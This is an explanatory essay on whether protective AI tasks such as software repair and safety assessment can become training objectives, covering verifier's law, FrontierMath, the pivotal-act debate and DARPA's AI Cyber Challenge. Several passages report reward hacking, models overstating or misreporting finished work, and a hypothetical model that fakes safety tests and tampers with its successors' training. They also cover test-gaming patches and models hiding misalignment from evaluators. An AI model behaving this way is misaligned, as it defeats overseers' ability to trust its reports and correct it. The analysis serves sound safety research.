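# Turning protective AI tasks into training objectives: what can be specified, what cannot, and what follows for alignment

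## What a fully specified training objective consists of

A machine learning model is a computer program containing a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for each input. Training changes the weights step by step to improve the model's score on a task. This score is the training objective, called a loss if lower is better and a reward if higher is better. The builders' wishes affect this process only if they affect the score.

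A protective task is one that, if done well, would reduce harm from advanced AI, whether people or AI systems do it. Examples include repairing software flaws, proving code correct, warning of biological threats and checking whether an AI system is safe. If people could turn such a task into a training objective, AI systems could practise it as intensively as they now practise programming and mathematics. Whether this is possible depends on what a training objective must contain.

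### From loss to reward

Language models are first trained to minimize a loss. Given the start of a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The training procedure uses calculus to compute the gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats with another piece of text. This works because each text contains the correct next word.

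Many tasks have no right answer to copy, but someone can still score a finished attempt. Reinforcement learning is used for these tasks. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at one problem, a checker scores each, and the procedure makes the attempts that beat the average more likely and the others less likely. If a model writes eight versions of a program and two pass an automatic test suite, the update favours the steps that led to those two. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the update favours none of them. When the checker is a program, the cycle can run continuously without a person reading anything.

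### The five parts of a task

A task that someone wants to train a model on has five parts:

- a supply of problem instances;
- the actions the model may take;
- an environment in which it takes them, and which returns to its starting state afterwards;
- a checker, which gives each attempt a score R;
- the real value V of the attempt, for which R stands.

Training raises the average of R over the instances, but people want a high average of V. An objective goes wrong where R and V differ, and in some tasks they barely do. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Jason Wei, 2025) gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side 1. The supply needs only this one instance, because a solution to an unsolved problem is worth having even if the method works nowhere else. An attempt consists of a position and an angle for each small hexagon, 33 numbers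 in all. The environment is an empty plane. The checker computes whether any two pieces overlap and how large the enclosing hexagon must be. That size determines both R and V, which are equal apart from rounding. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, has worked on this problem.

A training objective must therefore meet three requirements, which concern different parts of it. A task is fully specified when its designers can define the instances, the permitted actions and the criterion of success so that every possible output has a definite score. It is testable when a checker can work out that score with little enough effort to do so many times. It is reproducible when the environment can return to the same state, so that a repeated attempt meets the same conditions. None of these requirements involves V, so a designer can meet all three with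 a score that measures the wrong thing, and training will still run smoothly.

When we apply the same five parts to the question of whether a new AI model is safe to deploy, the first problem is the supply of instances. Each new model is one instance, developers produce few of them, and the earlier ones differ from the next in the way that matters. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that researchers can currently test their methods reliably only on models weaker than people, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch. The permitted actions also have no natural boundary, since an assessor may run behavioural tests, inspect the model's internals, build deliberately misaligned models for comparison, or invent a new method.

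The environment is a bigger problem. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A drug developer learns a lot by giving a drug to patients, but it could kill them. Tests in petri dishes are safe but may mislead. Developers of systems meant to make money can move gradually from safe feedback to direct feedback. A trading program, for example, can start with a virtual wallet and later use a real one. Griffin argues that a superintelligent system can't be tested directly, because if deploying it caused a catastrophe, nobody could correct the weights and start again.

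An overall safety assessment should give a calibrated estimate of the probability that the system is safe. Calibrated means, for example, that about one in a hundred of the cases given a 1% risk goes wrong. Scoring such an estimate by outcomes would require hundreds of comparable deployments and a count of the disasters. Assessors therefore use proxies such as automated auditing, in which an AI agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaviour and a second model judges the transcript. In *Alignment is not solved* (2025), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, calls it the best available measure of alignment but also "very imperfect". Here V is what the audited model will do once it has real power to do harm, and R is the second model's judgement of what it did in a staged test.

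### Verifier's law

Wei claims that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He calls this verifier's law and breaks verifiability into five conditions.

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
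4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions by quality as well as pass or fail them.

Wei's explanation is that when the conditions hold, training can take many gradient steps, and each step carries a lot of information. He adds that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. For example, reading code for errors is tedious, but once someone has written good test cases, those tests can be used to check any number of solutions. Much of the practical work on protective tasks is preparation of this kind.

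The law is a rule of thumb. Wei doesn't measure "ease", and his main evidence is that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. He also remarks that benchmarks which fail the first four conditions struggle to become popular, which weakens the inference. If researchers mostly publish checkable tests, the record shows that AI can solve checkable tasks but shows little about how it would have done on others. The five conditions describe the checker and its relation to V, but not whether it is safe to run the attempt. Safety isn't an issue for the hexagons, but it is for deploying a dangerous model, where a fast, accurate check doesn't help if it can only happen after the damage.

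A more basic objection, which Wei concedes, is that checking work is not always easier than producing it. Confirming the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it benefits the population would take years. Mathematics has clearer cases, such as multiplying two large primes, which is easy, while confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors may be computationally very hard.

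In the prime example, the difficulty disappears if the producer must supply the two factors. The standard reply applies the same idea more widely: a checker can reject any output that comes without evidence the checker can follow. A second AI can also look for faults in the first AI's work, since confirming a reported fault is usually much easier than finding it. Leike claims in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that checking is easier than producing for academic research in general, including alignment research.

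The reply works for claims that a flaw exists, which one example can settle. It is weaker for claims that no flaw exists, which cover every input and every circumstance. When a critic stops reporting faults, someone who has repaired each one still does not know whether there are others the critic failed to find. An adversary makes this much worse by hiding the fault where the checker looks least, whereas an honest producer's mistakes fall more or less at random. The objection does not refute verifier's law, which applies only to tasks that are easy to verify, but it does mean that fewer tasks qualify. Protective tasks are affected more than most, because claims such as "this software has no hole an attacker can use" and "this model will not turn on its users" are claims that something is absent.

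### A test of the law: FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built to be hard for AI, and Tier 4 is the hardest part. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems, each condensing a few weeks of research into one question with an automatically checkable answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a methodology that closely matches the five parts. The model receives a problem, may reason and run Python code within a limit of a million tokens (fragments of words), and must submit a short program that returns the answer. Each code run can last up to 30 seconds, and nothing carries over from one run to the next. A correct answer scores 1, and anything else scores 0. All of Wei's conditions hold except the continuous reward, and he notes that averaging over many questions can substitute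 for it.

When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5% (量子位 [QbitAI], *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026). Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3% for the leading model a few days later. Epoch AI wrote at the time that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. By January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31% (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*). In September 2026, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 97.6% for the new model. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the strongest models.

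The first and last scores in that series come from different problem sets. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems; in Tier 4 it repaired twelve of the original fifty and removed seven. One of the most carefully built checkers in the field had been partly wrong for almost a year. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* includes one case where the grader was at fault and another where the problem statement was, so R and V differed even though no one had cheated. The corrections cannot explain the rise, because thirty-one of the original problems needed no repair, and at launch all models in all their runs had together solved three problems.

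A further complication is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) discloses that OpenAI also held 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems and their solutions. If training on those problems had inflated the scores, GPT-5.4 Pro would be expected to do better on them than on the rest, but it scored 25% on the problems OpenAI held and 55% on the others. This is reassuring about an earlier model on the uncorrected set, but only indirectly reassuring about GPT-6 Astra.

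The checker compares only final answers, so a lucky extrapolation gets the same score of 1 as an argument a mathematician would accept. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier models had found numerical shortcuts to answers, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

Overall, the case supports the half of the law that predicts fast progress where checking is easy, but it does not isolate checkability as the cause, since models improved for many reasons in those fourteen months. Another result weighs against the law. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 open problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. They required a proof or disproof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof and is about as good as a checker gets. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra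 solved two problems (3%) and the other four systems solved none. This does not refute the law, which applies only to tasks that are possible to solve, but that proviso makes the law hard to refute, since nobody can say beforehand which open conjectures are within reach. A model also learns nothing from a perfect checker if every attempt scores zero, as with the eight failed programs above.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

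Leike introduced the terms "crisp" and "fuzzy" for tasks in November 2024, and Bowkis and colleagues build on them. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on its correct answers. A fuzzy task, such as discussing what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. The two are ends of a spectrum, and real work mixes them. For example, an automated search for a model's weaknesses has fuzzy parts even though it looks crisp, because someone has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

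Models can still be trained on fuzzy tasks. Nobody can write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise one easily, and their labels make a good R. The serious obstacle is hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement makes systematic errors.

Writers differ on where the fuzziness comes from. The textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, attributes it to inherent subjectivity and variability in what counts as a correct response. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike considers questions such as whether a person came to harm somewhere in an AI agent's long series of actions. He assumes that the truth is "out there somewhere" and that people can only build proxies for it. Leike's view usually fits protective tasks better, because whether a model will behave dangerously after deployment is a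 question of fact, but the answer comes too late to use in training.

### The right objective and the faithful learner

Even if R equals V on every training instance, the trained system may not come to pursue what the score measured. Training rewards behaviour on the instances it uses, and different inner tendencies can produce the same behaviour there. A model that repairs programs under a flawless test suite may acquire the tendency to make programs correct or the tendency to make tests pass. Both tendencies earn full marks in training, but they can lead to different behaviour when the model works on a program with poor tests. The literature often calls the question of whether R matches V outer alignment, and the question of what the trained system pursues inner alignment. Usage is loose, however, and the essay *types and degrees of alignment* doubts that the distinction helps on balance.

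Bowkis and colleagues split the case for relying on a training proxy into three claims. The first is that success on the proxy indicates success on the true task, the second is that this link holds when the system moves from training into use, and the third is that the system's performance also survives the move. A designer can investigate the link by studying the two tasks, but whether performance survives depends on what the particular model learned. Separating the claims helps in interpreting evidence, since observed misbehaviour seldom shows which one failed. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that current systems oversell their work and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. The graders may have rewarded work that only looked complete, which would be an instance of reward hacking, where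 a system raises the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Or the graders may have been sound on the tasks they saw, and the models generalised incorrectly to tasks that nobody had graded. A better grader would fix the first problem but might not fix the second.

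## Whether any task is both safe to train on and protective enough

Even if a task has a sound score and a model learns it faithfully, the task may do little to reduce the danger from advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this is true of every task that developers could practise safely. His June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* lists 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would by default kill everyone. Several of them together form an argument about which tasks are worth training on.

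### The pivotal-act argument

1. Some act must stop other people from building a dangerous AI. A careful developer who builds only a weak, harmless system changes little, because a less careful one will soon build a stronger system. Yudkowsky calls an act that prevents this a pivotal act.
2. No weak system can perform a pivotal act. If weak abilities were enough, people could perform the act today without AI.
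3. No known task allows millions of cheap, safe practice runs and also produces an ability strong enough for a pivotal act.
4. Developers must therefore train a system under safe conditions and count on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones, where a mistake could be fatal.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He doesn't recommend it, but uses it as a slight overestimate of how much power the real act would need. An AI couldn't practice it in the real world. "You don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs", he writes, because people would notice. A designer might be able to specify success, but nobody could reset the environment, and a simulation would give only the safe, possibly misleading feedback that Griffin describes.

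He would settle for a system that carries out such a task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that people could avoid having to trust the system by inspecting its plan before anyone carried it out. He writes that "[t]here is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once checked. His claim covers only outputs powerful enough to be pivotal, which he expects to depend on facts about the world that people don't know. He compares this to showing an air conditioner's design to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study it closely and still not understand why cold air comes out.

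### Task-based AGI

MIRI had earlier looked for ways to make the act easier to specify. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, an article on the wiki Arbital, describes an agent that pursues short-term goals set by its users and does no long-term planning of its own. If the users could choose a pivotal task, finding a safe way to do it might be simpler than specifying everything people value. The agent could ask about ambiguous instructions and would need only as much power as the task required.

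The article's example is an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. Even this simple-looking criterion leaves out much of what the users want. The agent should not run people over, choose poisonous paint because it is cheaper, or paint everything in sight in case some of it is a car. Researchers hoped to exclude such results without naming each one, for example by penalising large effects of any kind or by building an agent that stops once it has done the job reasonably well. These ideas have their own problems, since an agent that minimises change might freeze everything within reach.

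In the discussion under the Arbital article, one participant proposed leaving most of this to learning. People would reject plans with large side effects, and the agent would learn to avoid such plans. This would turn vague philosophical questions into precise technical ones, because each would become a question of how to earn more reward in some training environment. The other participant worried that a simple system might seem to learn a concept perfectly only because its tests resembled its training problems.

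A participant in the same discussion gave a robotics example of this difficulty, heard from the researcher Chelsea Finn. Researchers demonstrated how to put a block into a slot, trained a robot to recognise success, and then trained it to produce what it recognised. The robot placed the block so that it appeared in the camera images to be in the slot but was actually far away. Adding data about the robot's joint positions fixed the problem. The researchers could see the mistake and try again, which Yudkowsky says developers could not do with a pivotal act.

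### Systems that are strong in one field only

One possible answer to the claim that weak systems can't help is a system that is superhuman in only one field. It might design molecular machines better than any person but be no better than a person at hacking or persuasion. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, expected narrow AI to become superhuman in "many types of scientific research", according to MIRI's summary of the debates. He was also optimistic about rewarding agents for doing well on bounded tasks.

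Yudkowsky answers that such ability does not stay narrow, just as nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, by lc, a member of the LessWrong forum, argues that events have proved him wrong on this. AI companies spend billions of dollars on practice environments for particular fields, and models improve much faster in the fields they train on than elsewhere. If skills spread easily between fields, lc argues, companies could train mostly on mathematics, where problems are cheap to generate, and wait for legal and programming skills to follow.

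Habryka, who disputed this in the comments, agrees that a chess program can be good at chess and nothing else. He takes Yudkowsky's claim to be about work as demanding as alignment research, where a system good enough to help would also be good at dangerous things. He thinks specialised training takes a model only slightly beyond the general frontier in one field, and that larger gains come from making the model better at everything. Another commenter leaned towards lc's view because they had seen reinforcement learning generalise less than it might have, but said the question was hard to settle without numbers. The relevant number is how much of the gain from training on one field shows up in others. lc assumes that AI companies have measured it, but nobody in the discussion could cite a figure.

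Even if skills stay narrow, protective work may not benefit. Habryka points out that training widens the gap in performance between tasks that are easy to verify and tasks that are not. He thinks much of the important alignment research is hard to verify, while AI systems could probably learn to improve AI itself through easily verified tasks. If he is right, verifier's law implies that models will be easier to train for the dangerous work than for the protective work. lc replies that companies already train models to catch reward hacking and to help with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Habryka accepts this but says current models are much worse at these tasks than at software engineering.

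### What "helping with alignment research" could mean

Alignment research is a hard task to give a narrow system, because it covers deception, security and the behaviour of agents. A system that excels at it may need the same knowledge that would make it dangerous. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) includes a debate about whether such a system could be both safe and useful. Yudkowsky said that asking for a system that is weak enough to be safe but can do a world-saving task is like asking for "nonwet water".

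He also complained that optimists keep their descriptions of AI "help" vague, which lets them assume a powerful kind when arguing that it would be useful and a modest kind when arguing that it would be safe. He distinguished three versions. An AI could give people the equivalent of a textbook from the future, which would be powerful enough to matter but dangerous. It could help with literature reviews, which would be safe but too weak. Or researchers could train it to translate the internal activity of neural networks into language people understand. Shah said he meant the translation work, and argued that a system could know a great deal about how network activity relates to human concepts without being very general.

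Yudkowsky expected the translation work to give people better evidence that their systems were planning to kill them, but no way to stop it. He did not object that the work was too dangerous. Shah answered that researchers could use the evidence to change the system, for instance by training it on cases designed to bring out bad behaviour. He concluded that he and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about how hard it is to align neural networks at all, rather than about which kind of help to choose. On that reading, the danger of the helper was a smaller part of their dispute than it first seemed.

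Yudkowsky also offered a test for modest proposals. If AI help with literature reviews could save the world, people should already be spending at least $50 million on human help with them. The test is useful, but it assumes that human labour could replace AI labour at an affordable price. Some protective work is worthwhile only when it is cheap enough to do everywhere. lc describes models that read an application's entire source code and try dozens of unusual cases overnight. A person could do any one of those checks, but few software owners would pay someone to do them all.

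### Small tasks and gradual steps

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied a week after Yudkowsky's essay appeared, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted many of the essay's points but rejected its picture of training. He expected early transformative systems to learn smaller tasks with short feedback loops and then combine those abilities in large projects, at first with many people involved. On this view, a system could practise writing code, running simulations and interpreting results, each of which could have its own score, and would not need to practise building a molecular factory a million times.

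lc counts this as a successful prediction, since companies now train models on large numbers of short tasks and scientists use the results in close collaboration. It answers the objection about the cost of practice, but someone still has to specify the whole project. Every component can pass its own check while the finished project does something that nobody wanted. Dividing the work therefore moves part of the specification problem to whoever divides it.

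Christiano also denies that good behaviour has to survive one enormous jump from safe systems to dangerous ones, because developers can keep training as capability gradually rises, so that each new system differs only a little from the last. He agrees with Yudkowsky that the first system able to overpower humanity must not fail, but thinks researchers can learn a lot from experiments before then. For example, they can study weak models that deceive their trainers. If they solve deception at that stage, they can then study the problems it would have hidden.

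Small steps in capability could still produce a large step in behaviour. Nate Soares of MIRI uses the term "sharp left turn" for a change in which a system's abilities suddenly generalise widely and its alignment does not keep up. One commenter on lc's post describes a scenario in which danger stays almost flat and then rises steeply. Several versions pass their safety tests, and then a slightly more capable one fakes the tests and tampers with the training of its successors. Another commenter claims that Anthropic's published assessments have become less confident with newer models, partly because the tests rely on models being unable to hide misalignment. lc, who had not read the assessments, answered that this seemed very possible. lc also notes in the post that no sharp gain in capability had arrived by 2026. That is evidence against an early jump, but people who expect a later jump and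 people who expect none would both predict smooth progress while systems cannot yet overpower people.

### Checking a plan before using it

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about human review, because checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of R&D. Like verifier's law, this claim holds less well when people must confirm that something is absent. In the GPU example, reviewers would have to show that the machines destroy only GPUs, without harming people or the AI's off switch. A commenter on lc's post suggests that understanding such a design could take months or years, which may be longer than the developers have.

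Yudkowsky supports his claim by saying that an AI whose actions people can fully understand in advance must be weaker than people in that field. lc offers computer security as a counterexample. In April 2026, AI models were much better at security research than lc, but lc expected to understand anything they did if they explained it. They were better mainly because they worked faster and checked more. This is evidence against a general rule that people can't check work better than their own. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's actual concern, a system trying to fool its reviewers, because lc's models were helping to patch lc's own software.

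### One act or many partial protections

All of these replies matter less if no single act has to save the world. Christiano thinks the search for such "pivotal acts" is a mistake. Aligned AI systems could reduce the risk by advancing alignment research, by showing people convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and by using up the "free energy", such as money and poorly guarded computers, that a hostile system would need in order to grow. He adds that a company powerful enough to shut down its rivals could also dictate a new world order, and governments would treat it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary political influence is more likely to succeed.

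Yudkowsky considered some measures of this kind and found them too weak. He thought having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would be "cool" but would not stop another company from destroying the world soon afterwards. He also argued that cooperation between powerful actors only delays the danger while chips and algorithms keep improving. lc answers that governments could delay development for more than two years if they were serious, because training a leading model now takes far more computing power than it did in 2022.

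Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) makes the case for partial protections more precise. In its simplified model, a developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built, and its safety range is the level of capability it knows how to make safe. The frontier has to stay within the range at every stage. Three "security factors" help keep it there. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation estimates how close the frontier is to the range's limit, and capability restraint slows the frontier's advance. AI systems can strengthen all three, and better protection then lets developers use stronger systems for more protective work. This safety loop competes with another, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI.

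Carlsmith treats capability as a single quantity. A commenter on *AI for AI safety* accepts this simplification but objects more strongly to the safety range, because a system's safety depends on much besides its capability. A model that is safe when it can only answer questions may be unsafe when it controls a company's computers. The safety loop may also start late if the abilities that speed up AI development arrive before those that help with protection.

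Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a publication of the research organisation Forethought, divide useful applications into tools for understanding what is coming, tools for coordination and tools aimed at particular risks. Combined with the proposals of Christiano, Shah, Carlsmith and lc, the main candidates are:

- Decision assistants would help leaders understand fast-moving situations and avoid catastrophic choices.
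- Automated negotiators would help AI companies and governments work towards shared goals.
- Biological surveillance would give early warning of dangerous outbreaks.
- Security tools would find and repair software flaws before an attacker could use them.
- Transcript reviewers would catch models that cheat or misdescribe their own work.
- Behavioural testers would provoke dangerous conduct under controlled conditions so that researchers could study it.
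- Interpretability tools would translate a model's internal activity into concepts people understand.
- Risk forecasters would estimate how dangerous the next level of capability is likely to be.
- Demonstrations would give legislators and other outsiders direct evidence of the danger.
- Automated alignment researchers would look for better ways to make the next generation of systems safe.

None of these would stop every other developer, so the question is whether they could be protective enough together. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that safety will come from defence in depth rather than from one brilliant idea. This is often called the Swiss cheese approach, because each layer has holes that the layers behind it cover.

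A calculation with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Suppose a hostile AI has to get past five protections, each of which stops half of all attempts. If the protections fail independently, one attempt in 32 succeeds, or about 3%. If a single ability, such as superhuman deception, defeats all five, any attempt that gets past one gets past the rest, so half succeed. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. At one in 32 per attempt, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is about 47%, and it approaches certainty as the attempts continue. But if protection improves enough to halve the chance of success with each attempt, the total risk levels off at about 6%.

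Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable system to defeat all the protections at once, and expects new developers to keep creating such systems until some act stops them. Carlsmith hopes that AI can improve the protections faster than the threat grows. Shah similarly says that many methods that don't solve alignment still raise the level of intelligence at which misalignment becomes fatal. The success of ordinary AI products cannot settle this disagreement, because it doesn't show how protections fail against a system trying to defeat all of them.

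The two positions differ in what developers must specify. If one act must suffice, training a system to score perfectly on software repair or transcript review achieves little by itself. Developers would have to specify one very large task, including everything the system must not do while carrying it out. They could never rehearse the task under real conditions, so success would depend mostly on whether the system's good behaviour carries over from training. Christiano himself doubts that any physical reward signal would be safe for an arbitrarily intelligent system to maximise as hard as it could, and prefers rewards that become smarter as the system does.

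If partial protections can add up, a task with an imperfect score is still worth training on, provided that other protections cover what the score misses. Developers can start with the well-specified tasks and improve the rest later. They still need to judge whether the protections fail in different ways and whether together they are enough for the next system. That judgement is an overall safety assessment, which developers cannot score in advance, however many well-specified tasks they have.

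## Repairing software flaws: tests as the checker

Software repair comes closest of the candidate protections to having a complete training objective. Instances are plentiful because public records describe many past flaws and people can plant new ones. The model's permitted action is to edit the program's source code. The environment is an isolated copy of the program, which researchers can delete and replace after each attempt. Most of the checking is automatic. The real value V of an attempt is a program that no longer has the flaw and otherwise works as before.

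### The repair loop

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and a patch is a change to the source code meant to remove it.

1. The model receives a program with a known or planted vulnerability and an input that triggers it, for example by making the program crash.
2. The model proposes a patch.
3. The checker rebuilds the program with the patch in place.
4. The checker runs the triggering input again to see whether the crash still happens.
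5. The checker runs the tests that the program's developers had already written.

The attempt scores 1 if the program builds, the trigger no longer works and the old tests pass. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a system that coordinates several AI repair agents, calls such a patch "plausible" rather than correct.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) uses a more careful version of step 4, in which the trigger must work on the original program, stop working after the patch, and work again once the patch is removed. This makes it unlikely that the crash stopped for an unrelated reason. The prototype produced patches for all 23 flaws it attempted, and all of them passed. But the AI agent reported these results itself, the researchers did not rerun the checks, and only 11 of the flaws came from an independent project.

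An invented example shows how the score can mislead. A photo viewer displays the captions stored in image files, but crashes when a caption is very long. The trigger is a photo with such a caption. The old tests open twenty photos without captions.

| Patch | Trigger still works? | Old tests | Score | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortens any caption that is too long | No | Pass | 1 | Repaired |
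| Shortens captions on screen but not in print | No | Pass | 1 | Printing the photo still crashes the viewer |
| Deletes the code that reads captions | No | Pass | 1 | No crash, but no captions either |

Training would reward all three equally, and deleting code is probably the easiest. Adding a test that displays a short caption would catch the third patch, and adding one that prints the photo would catch the second. But each new test covers only the mistakes its author thought of. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) calls checks of this kind "complete but not sound", meaning that a correct patch will pass them, but an incorrect one may too.

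### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tried this loop on a large scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended with a final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who include organisers and members of the winning team and two other finalist teams, describe the design in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, where each team's system worked for about 143 hours without human help, with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of access to language models.

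The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in real open-source programs written in C and Java. They made most of the vulnerabilities by hand, basing them on past flaws, so that the language models could not have seen the answers in training. A patch earned 3 to 6 points and an input that triggered a vulnerability earned 1 to 2, with fewer points for late submissions. Teams could also earn points by judging whether warnings from code-scanning tools were real, and by linking findings about the same flaw.

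In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had triggered itself. The organisers strengthened the checker for the final by running every patch against the triggering inputs from all the teams, so a patch that blocked one route to a flaw could fail on an input that took another. They also penalised teams that submitted many wrong answers, but a team that was right half the time lost only 6% of its score. Theori and Fuzzing Brain finished third and fourth even though fewer than a third of their patches were valid. Without the penalty, Theori would have finished second.

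DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and the average cost was about $152 per competition task. The results slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* show that a "task" means any success, including a correct verdict on a scanner's warning, so the cost of a working patch may have been quite different.

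Because the programs were real, the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 such flaws and 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws in ten projects, with 12 patched. According to the slides, the teams wrote three of the 11 patches DARPA counted without an input that triggered the flaw, so they could not have run the loop's central check on those patches with an input of their own.

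The final also showed that a resettable environment takes a lot of engineering. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams' scores to whether their systems kept running. The network analyser Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once built, which probably brought down two of the leading systems. The check could also be unreliable. One planted flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that ran the input once threw away a valid finding. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that used only standard methods, but used them reliably, would have finished in the top three.

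### How many accepted patches are wrong

To find out what the automatic checks had missed, Zhang and colleagues gave two AI repair agents each planted flaw, along with its triggering input and crash report. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, and a simpler one called MultiRetrieval. Two experts then reviewed the patches that built, stopped the triggering input from causing a crash, and passed the functional tests.

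| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Of these, accepted by the experts | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 | 31 | 46% |
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 | 33 | 38% |

MultiRetrieval did slightly better on the automatic checks, while the experts rated Claude Code slightly higher. Some of the rejected patches treated only the symptom, for instance by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing its cause. Others fixed an error in only one of the several places where it occurred. A patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, which no test checked. Another introduced a memory leak.

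Producing the patches cost $222 in model usage for MultiRetrieval and $120 for Claude Code. Reviewing them took about a week of expert work for each agent. Expert review is more accurate than the tests, but training may need many thousands of scored attempts, so it is far too slow to serve as the reward. Developers can have experts review a sample of patches to estimate how often the tests are wrong.

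Better automatic checks partly reduce the difference. The finalists with more accurate patches tended to test them against several inputs that trigger the flaw, test the patched program further, or have a language model review the result. About 16% of the patches from Team Atlanta, the winner, and about 21% of those from Trail of Bits were still wrong. Shellphish had no wrong patches, but Zhang and colleagues think this is partly due to strict filtering and which flaws it happened to patch.

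The experiment used models from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes, but the problem remains. *P2Patch* (October 2026) took 101 publicly recorded vulnerabilities and kept testing each patch after the usual checks had accepted it. In 41% of runs, the further tests got past an accepted patch. When the system added each such failure to the checker and tried again, the final patches did better on tests it had not used during repair. One measure of how much they blocked rose from 0.78 to 0.85, and another from 0.42 to 0.63. The paper calls its method bounded testing and does not claim that it proves a patch complete.

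Automatic repair should be compared with ordinary patching, which also produces many faulty patches. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites a study that found about 12% of security patches defective, with 7% failing to remove the flaw fully and 5% adding a new one. The studies used different flaws and standards, so these percentages only suggest that automatic repair was still less reliable than existing practice.

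### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject a good solution. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of ordinary programming problems taken from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the developers fixed it, but never sees the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The rest should pass both before and after.

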